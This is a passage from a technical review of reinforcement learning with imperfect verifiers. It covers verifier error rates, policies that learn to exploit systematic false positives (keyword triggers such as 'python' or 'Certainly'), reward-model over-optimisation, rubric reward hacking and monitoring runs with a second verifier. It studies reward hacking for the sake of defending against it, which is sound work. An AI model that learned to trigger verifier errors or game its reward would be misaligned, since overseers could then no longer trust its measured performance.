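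The two rows with $J = 0.3$ should match if only $J$ mattered. Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, because the error rate shrinks as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only as $1/t$ with them. The division by $\sigma$ is a more likely explanation. When a model is right 13% of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. Groups of eight answers, as in this experiment, narrow that difference but don't reverse it. By the same formula, false negatives would become the more harmful error once the model is right more than half the time.

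### How often verifiers err

Programs that compare a final answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. The error rate also depends heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One set-up also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

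Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The checker's false negative rate, the share of all correct answers that it rejected, also depends on how many correct answers it accepted. If it had accepted another 226,000 answers, all of them correct, that rate would have been 28%.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs, tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because they cover only some of the cases. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a fuller set of tests rejected. When the researchers inspected these programs, only about half were really wrong, so the fuller tests had errors too. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but still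 passed. That figure is the share of tasks that someone can exploit with effort, which may be far higher than the share of wrong patches that pass in ordinary use.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) audited a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. That share doesn't directly give either error rate, but a model trained on the broken tasks would repeatedly receive wrong rewards on the same questions.

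Formal proof checkers are the most reliable of these programs at what they check. The core of Lean, a widely used proof system, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. One pipeline translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

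Model judges are language models that decide whether an answer is correct. They often accept wrong answers, and some approve answers because of superficial wording, or even answers with no content. Larger judges are not reliably less prone to these errors. Some judges instead tend to reject correct answers, as the following rates from Gupta and Joshi show.

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ |
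|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The third row comes from a different test, which used artificially corrupted wrong answers, so it can't be used to rank the reward model against the other two verifiers. All three values of $J$ are well above zero, so each verifier would be good enough to learn from if its errors were random.

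### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error is *systematic* when it depends on a property of the answer, such as its format, length or use of a particular word. The policy can then learn to produce that property or to avoid it. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy produces the relevant property often enough for training to reinforce it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers could add errors deliberately and still measure true accuracy. They trained each model for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. Each model then answered each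 of 500 new questions 16 times. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
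| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors at a rate of 50% lowered Qwen's score by less than 4 points, while the keyword "python" eliminated nearly all of its ability to do the task. The trained models wrote Python-like code, rather than just adding the word to their usual working, and made up the output because they had no way to run the code. One answer to the sum above was −33.054, while the correct result is 79.637.

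Rewarding any answer that contained "Certainly" did less damage, because a model can put the word in front of valid reasoning. Qwen still scored 21 points lower than it did with a perfect verifier. Once every answer contains the word, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the model stops learning. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate likewise rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stalled.

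False negatives gave the policy an incentive to change its habits, but not to become less accurate. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repeated English words. After a delay, both improved at arithmetic. Such adaptation is possible only if the verifier accepts correct answers in some form. If the verifier rejects every answer on a subject, the model can't learn that subject.

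To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that answer $i$ would have under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. The researchers then chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's answers, and trained OLMo once with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

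| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers leads to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers tends to disappear before training can amplify it. Phrases associated with correct answers spread whether they are rare or common, and accuracy then levels off too early. These are single runs over a narrow range of frequencies, so the boundary between "rare" and "common" is rough.

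The initial error rate predicts much less. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted by letting it accept approximate answers only on one side of the correct value. The results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model in one direction.

### Why studies disagree about noisy verifiers

Gupta and Joshi discuss two 2026 papers whose titles seem to contradict each other: *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang.

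Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report one of the best-known results suggesting that verifier errors can be harmless, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained models on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Training failed when 50% were flipped, where $J = 0$.

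Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. With 30% of questions flipped, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0, even though $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. Llama was also weaker than Qwen without noise, and Lv and colleagues conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability from pretraining tolerate noisy rewards. Their other experiment supports this. They rewarded Qwen for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and it reached 70.21% before its answers grew too long and accuracy declined. Qwen therefore didn't need many correct verdicts to do well on this test. Random rewards have also improved a Qwen model. Qwen's 72% under heavy noise is thus weak evidence that noise would be harmless for another model or for a task the model can't already do.

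How researchers add noise also matters. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the verdicts on single answers, rather than on whole questions, hardly counts as noise and only slows learning. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite on programming tasks, according to Gupta and Joshi: flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of single answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Part of the reason may be that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all eight answers in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves every advantage at zero, but flipping one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network.

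Zhu and Kang studied another kind of error by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Unlike random flips, these labels favour the mistakes that the model already tends to make.

Gupta and Joshi propose that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence for false positives supports this explanation well. The best evidence comes from the experiments on decimal sums, which changed the kind of error but kept the task, model and algorithm the same. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern across three seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Their instruction-tuned Qwen model is a useful control because it never wrote "python", so the flaw that had ruined the base model did not harm it.

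There is less evidence from natural verifiers, but it supports the same conclusion. The leaky programming tests inflated training reward without affecting held-out accuracy, and their false positives did not increase over 800 steps. By contrast, when the policy learned to fool a judge, measured reward rose while true accuracy fell. Both verifiers accept wrong answers, and only exploitation explains why their effects differ so much.

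But exploitability doesn't explain every failure. Llama collapsed under random flips that it couldn't exploit, and OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random. Gupta and Joshi also report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in one set of experiments, depending mainly on the model. Their KL penalty and fixed training budget left less room for a slow run to catch up, so the error rate still matters when the training budget is limited. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 use a Qwen model, so it's unclear how far Qwen's tolerance for verifier errors extends to other models.

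The "python" experiment also shows most clearly where $J$ fails. That verifier never rejected a correct answer, so $J = 1 - \rho^+$ could not fall below zero. Under the theory for random errors, the model could then learn slowly or not at all, but it could not get worse. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 20.6% to 0.6%, because the false positives belonged to one kind of wrong answer, which training could select.

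### Auditing a verifier

An audit has to estimate both error rates and then find out whether the errors have something in common.

1. Collect answers from the policy that is about to be trained, and take one answer per question. Errors cluster by question. One study found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight answers to the same question. At that level, 200 answers from 25 questions carry about as much information as 42 independent ones.
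2. Draw random samples from the accepted and the rejected answers separately. A single mixed sample may contain very few of one kind.
3. Have people check the sample without seeing the verifier's verdict, or use a more reliable program. Adding more model judges helps less than it seems to, since their errors overlap. In one test, nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.
4. Convert the results into error rates, with intervals.
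5. Compare the errors with the correct verdicts and look for shared features, such as length, format, language, opening words or missing content.

The conversion is easy to get wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts 3,000 of 10,000 answers and rejects 7,000, and reviewers check 200 from each pile. They find 4 wrong answers among the accepted ones (2%) and 14 correct answers among the rejected ones (7%). Scaled up, this gives 60 false positives, 2,940 correct acceptances, 490 false negatives and 6,510 correct rejections. Hence

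$$\rho^+ = \frac{60}{60+6510} \approx 0.9\%, \qquad \rho^- = \frac{490}{490+2940} \approx 14.3\%$$

and $J$ is about 0.85. The 95% intervals for the two samples run from 0.8% to 5.0% and from 4.2% to 11.4%. They translate into a false positive rate of roughly 0.4% to 2.3% and a false negative rate of roughly 9% to 21%, so $J$ could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.76 and 0.91.

A confidence interval from a random sample can rule out a useless verifier but not a dangerous one. Even if reviewers find no errors in 200 accepted answers, up to 1.5% of all accepted answers could still be wrong, and those errors could all share one trigger. The auditor therefore needs more than the random sample to find features that false positives have in common. If three of four false positives are unusually short, for example, the auditor can write fifty short wrong answers and see how many the verifier accepts.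 An acceptance rate near 100% reveals a systematic error. The auditor can then count how often the policy already produces answers with that feature and estimate the feature's conditional advantage from the reviewed answers.

A short trial run, like the one that checks a reward for reversals, can reveal triggers for verifier errors that no reviewer thought of. Reviewers can look for them among the accepted answers that became common during the run. An audit of the starting model can miss these errors because error rates may grow as the policy changes.

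### Correcting for errors

When the audit finds a specific fault, repairing it is usually better than adjusting the training. If an answer checker rejects too many correct answers, a small model can recheck only the rejected ones. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%, but they didn't report how many wrong answers the second check let through. For unit tests, an audit of 16 programs per task identified the 18 worst test suites, and repairing those removed about half of the false positives.

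If errors remain but are random, the training program can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two methods. The *backward correction* replaces the reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.44 and a rejected one gets −0.03. A correct answer then averages $0.70 \times 1.44 - 0.30 \times 0.03 \approx 1$ and a wrong one averages about 0, as they should. When $J$ is small, dividing by it produces very large rewards, which makes training unstable.

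The *forward correction* requires only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is zero for a correct answer, since $0.70 \times 0.3 - 0.30 \times 0.7 = 0$, and −0.68, which is $-J$, for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers, and correct answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier.

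Each correction works only if the program applies it after GRPO normalises the rewards. GRPO normalises by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When only two rewards are possible, this gives the same advantages whatever their values, as long as the higher one stays higher.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in a test with artificial format errors, but with real verifiers it beat a rule-based reward by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even when given the true error rates. No one has tested either method against an exploitable false positive, and there is little reason to expect either to work, because both treat all accepted answers alike. An answer that fools the verifier therefore keeps its advantage over one that doesn't.

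Occasionally using a perfect verifier helps with exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues found that correct rewards on one step in ten were enough to delay learning rather than let it plateau early. When the trigger was "python", they needed correct rewards on every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the flawed verifier accepted all their answers and they learned only from the steps with correct rewards.

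## Keeping the objective fixed as the model changes

An audit measures a verifier on the answers that a model gives at one moment. Training then changes the model, and a thousand steps later the same verifier may have to judge very different answers. Three things can stay fixed or change during a run:

- The *reward function* is fixed if the same answer to the same prompt always earns the same reward.
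- Its *accuracy on current outputs* is fixed if it makes errors as often on the policy's present answers as on its earlier ones.
- The *situation* is fixed if the policy keeps facing the same mix of prompts and the same environment, including any opponent.

A reward function can become much less accurate even if it doesn't change. Suppose a language model judges solutions to the triangle problem without an answer key. It accepts 95% of correct solutions, 5% of wrong solutions with an obvious slip, and 90% of wrong solutions that are neatly argued. At first, one wrong solution in ten is neatly argued, so the false positive rate is $0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 13.5\%$. Later, nine in ten are, and the rate is 81.5%. Youden's index has fallen from 0.815 to 0.135, although the judge is the same.

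Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, took a model that both makes and interprets images, froze the interpreting part, and trained the model on its scores. On a stored set of good and bad images, this frozen judge scored 0.812 at every checkpoint (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking), because neither the judge nor the images had changed. But the judge's rank correlation with a panel of outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 on the images the model was currently making, a decline that rerunning the stored test could not have revealed.

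Williams's theorem holds even when the reward is inaccurate, but then a rising reward need not mean better answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when updates follow the exact gradient in tiny steps, the share of answers that the verifier accepts can't fall, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong can rise or fall.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Many tasks, such as summarising an article, have no answer key. For these tasks, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict their choices. They use the reward model's scores to train the policy, the model that produces the answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A frozen reward model is a fixed reward function, but it learned from comparisons of an earlier policy's answers.

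Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the policy moves away from those answers. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling (drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score), and recorded the gold score.

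Let $d = \sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the initial policy. The change in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ well.

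For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at a distance of $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ from the starting policy. By the same formula, the gain falls to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peak was later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A policy with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so a larger policy did not over-optimise sooner in this range.

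Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is a normally distributed gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, each extra proxy point predicts an average gain of half a gold point. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on the kinds of answers the policy is moving toward. Answer length is a plausible example. Longer answers may be better among the training pairs, and the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

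Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain from $M$ comparisons is at most

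$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the current prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the initial policy can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation.

They also raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights. The best gold score grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. In these experiments, they selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

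Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers brings its training data closer to the answers it has to judge. Gao and colleagues calculate that $k$ rounds of retraining should add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, if the constants stay the same and the distances add across rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a small policy of 410 million weights. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, although the gains diminished after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was robust, while policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover.

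Newer systems often use a language model, called a verifier, to check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. With the weak verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

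A fixed verifier can therefore remain about as accurate as it was, at least over one run. The weak verifier harmed the model, whose score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The verifier's kinds of mistake stayed largely the same during training, but the model triggered them more often. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion.

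### When better models make subtler mistakes

A verifier can also become less accurate as the policy becomes more capable. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and check solutions without an answer key. They measured the *true negative rate*, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. On mathematics problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

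Much of this is explained by the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while a strong model may overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong result. The Qwen verifier may also accept more wrong answers from a model in its own family, but that would not fully explain why true negative rates fell for nearly all verifiers and in all three subject areas. A verifier with an answer key largely avoids the problem because it can check the final number however convincing the argument is.

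Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models. Youden's index then drops from 0.63 to 0.12, and the learning signal loses about four fifths of its strength. A verifier can become nearly useless for further training even though most of the solutions it accepts are correct. If the weaker model is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 90%, the share of wrong solutions among the accepted ones falls from 44% to 9%.

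Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy comes to produce exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), where the verifier's error rate rose during training when the researchers updated only the generator, and fell when they updated both.

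If the policy's own training can change the verifier, the objective is no longer fixed, because reward can rise through changes to the verifier instead of better answers. This can happen by accident when the policy and verifier share weights. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model wrote and judged its own answers. Its measured reward rose while its accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. When Chen and Pan let their image judge share the generator's changing weights, its score on the stored images fell from 0.812 to 0.630.

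### When the opponent changes

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself. The rules never change, and the reward is perfectly accurate. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. But the opponent is part of the situation, and it changes whenever the policy does.

Suppose the first version always plays rock. Paper beats rock, so the second version always plays paper. The third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so the training reward looks perfect, but after three rounds of training the policy is back where it began.

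Training against all past versions avoids this. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors among the versions so far. Against a random past version, rock earns $s - p$ on average, paper earns $r - s$ and scissors earns $p - r$. The next version plays whichever move earns most, and keeps the previous move if there is a tie. If the first version plays rock, the next three play paper, then six play scissors, nine play rock, twelve play paper and so on. The runs get longer, but each is a smaller fraction of the history than the one before, so $r$, $p$ and $s$ all approach one third.

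The table shows how much the best possible opponent can win per game.

| Versions so far | Against the latest version | Against a random past version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.026 |

The latest version always plays one move, so it is as easy to beat as ever. Only the mixture of versions improves, so the designer has to keep the old versions and choose among them at random, or train one policy to imitate the mixture. George Brown proposed this procedure, called fictitious play, in 1951. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the mixture converges to optimal play in any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, the mixture may cycle instead of converging.

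There is a fixed objective behind these games. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the policy's average reward against opponent $\sigma$, the policy should maximise its worst case,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\sigma}\ u(\pi,\sigma)$$

which doesn't depend on the current opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time guarantees an average of 0, and no policy can guarantee more. The win rate against the latest version doesn't measure progress towards this goal. Results against a varied set of saved opponents give at least a rough measure.

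### Changing the objective on purpose

Designers also change rewards and tasks deliberately. Some changes move the optimum, while others affect only how training approaches it.

| Change | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|
| Adding the same constant to every answer's reward | None |
| Adding a potential-based bonus | None |
| Giving the parts of a reward new weights | Usually moves it |
| Changing the mix of tasks | None if one policy can be best at every task; otherwise may move it |
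| Adding a KL penalty | Moves it towards the reference policy |

Changing the weights in a reward matters whenever answers involve a trade-off, such as between completeness and brevity. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) treats an edit to a reward model like a change in prices, and uses this analogy to forecast the direction and size of the resulting change in the policy.

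If a model can learn only one rule for all triangles, the best rule depends on the task mix. If 70% of the questions have right angles and 30% have 60-degree angles, the best choice is the Pythagorean theorem. If the proportions are reversed, it is the rule for 60 degrees. A model that can read the angle and choose the matching rule is optimal under both mixes, so changing the proportions affects only what it learns first.

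With a KL penalty, the optimum has a simple form, which Aouad and colleagues use in their experiments. In the notation used earlier, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

If the base model solves the triangle problem 25% of the time, the optimal policy with a penalty weight of 1 ($\eta = 1$) solves it 48% of the time. With DeepSeekMath's weight of 0.04 ($\eta = 25$), the optimal policy solves it almost every time. But if the base model found the right answer once in a trillion attempts, the optimal policy with that same weight would solve it about 7% of the time. Resetting the reference policy during a run also changes the optimal policy.

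A penalty that changes the optimum in theory may do little more in practice than end training early. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was the same with and without a KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy converge sooner, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini and ignored a random part of each rubric at every step. This should change only the path training takes, not its target. They show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout only rescales the average advantage and adds noise. On science questions, a stronger judge gave the ordinary run an average of 50.4% between steps 400 and 600, and gave 57.4% to a run that ignored about half the criteria. Both runs had peaked near 70% and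 then declined. That fits a slower approach to the same flawed target, although they don't claim to have established why dropout helps.

### Monitoring a run with a second verifier

A second verifier can show when a rising reward stops meaning better answers. It should be more accurate than the training verifier and make different mistakes, and it must not supply any training reward. It can be slow because it scores only a sample:

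1. Set aside a few hundred prompts before training.
2. At regular intervals, let the current policy answer them, and score the same answers with both verifiers.
3. Plot the two scores and the gap between them.
4. Stop according to a rule written down before the run.

Yang and colleagues did the first three steps every 20 training steps, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second judge. In their ordinary medical run, both scores rose until about step 240. The second judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the second judge's score ended 21.5 points below its peak. The training verifier's score does not reveal this kind of decline. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or next to the final checkpoint.

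In that study, the second judge cost 20 times as much per token as the first. If training uses 512 answers per step, as DeepSeek-R1's did, it uses 10,240 in 20 steps. Having the second judge score 500 answers over those 20 steps would roughly double the cost of verification.

The size of the gap between the two verifiers' scores means little, because one verifier may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The gap can also widen while both scores are improving, so the stopping rule should depend on the second verifier's score. One possible rule is to stop training when that score has been at least 3 points below its best for three checks in a row, then return to the checkpoint where it was highest. A single small dip may be chance, because the standard error is about 2 points with 500 pass-or-fail answers.

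This rule would have ended the science run well before step 600. In the medical run, the score between steps 400 and 600 averaged only 3 points below its peak, so the rule might have ended that run late or not at all. A larger sample would allow a tighter threshold. Choosing the threshold in advance matters because anyone who has seen the training reward rise will be tempted to excuse a fall in the other curve. The best checkpoint's score is partly due to luck, so its final evaluation needs fresh prompts.

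The second verifier may also become less accurate, so people should check some of its verdicts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking answers that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly under independent validation, and people can check the verdicts on those first. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score.

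A verifier's measured accuracy can fall even if the verifier hasn't got worse. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) consider a checker that tests only one requirement, such as the answer's format, when success also requires a correct answer. They measure how often the checker ranks a success above a failure, counting ties as half. A perfect format checker scored 0.92 on school-maths answers before training, when only 16% of the failures had the right format. After training, 96% of the failures did, and the same checker scored 0.52. An audit should therefore test each component of a verifier on answers that violate the requirement it checks.

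If the verifier has become unreliable, retraining it requires outside evidence. Chen and Pan retrained their judge five times on its own labels, and its best agreement with the outside panel fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. The new data should also include old failures. Cieślak and Łubiński found that a checker retrained only on a good policy's outputs got worse at recognising errors that the policy no longer made, and that keeping those errors in the data prevented this. A retrained verifier is a new reward function, so its scores should not be plotted as a continuation of the old reward curve. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, even a successful correction stops holding after the next round of training, so the comparison with a second verifier must continue.

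## Checking that training can find the reward

A model can't learn from a correct, stable reward until one of its attempts earns it. If the model never answers 10 to the triangle problem, the verifier scores every attempt 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. Training therefore depends heavily on the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at a task that the verifier accepts.

### Groups without signal

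GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is 0. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus (a small reward for staying unpredictable) can still change the weights, but those changes don't depend on which answers were right.

A useful group needs at least one success and one failure. If the pass rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, a group of $G$ attempts contains both with probability

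$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Chance that 16 attempts include a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 99.997% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.999 | 1.6% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a question produces a useful group about once in 63 visits. The average pass rate over many questions can hide how rarely they produce useful groups. If a model solves each question one time in ten, 81% of its groups are useful. If it always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, its average pass rate is the same, but none of its groups are useful.

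Larger groups help up to a point. If a question has a pass rate of 0.001, raising the number of attempts from 16 to 512 raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 40%. But the extra attempts could have gone to other questions or more updates. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared group sizes from 8 to 2,048 under fixed sampling budgets. On problems that the base model solved in at most one of 16 attempts, groups of 512 ended with a lower average reward than smaller groups. Much of the extra sampling went to problems that the model kept failing.

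### Why blind trial fails on long tasks

A combination lock with $N$ dials and $k$ positions on each has $k^N$ settings. A random setting opens it with probability $k^{-N}$, so guessing at random takes $k^N$ attempts on average, or a million for six dials with ten digits each. Avoiding repeats only cuts that number by about half, while adding a seventh dial multiplies it by ten.

Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, then move to the second, and so on, needing at most $kN = 60$ tries. The lock has as many settings as before, but with feedback on each dial, the maximum number of tries grows linearly with $N$ instead of exponentially.

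A reward for the final answer alone gives no credit for partial progress. Pretraining makes each step more likely to succeed than blind guessing would, but the chance of completing the whole task still shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a six-step task in 26% of attempts, and a sixty-step task about once in 650,000 attempts.

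### Coverage

Huang and colleagues summarise how easily a policy finds optimal responses in one number, its *coverage*:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y_x^* \mid x)}\right]$$

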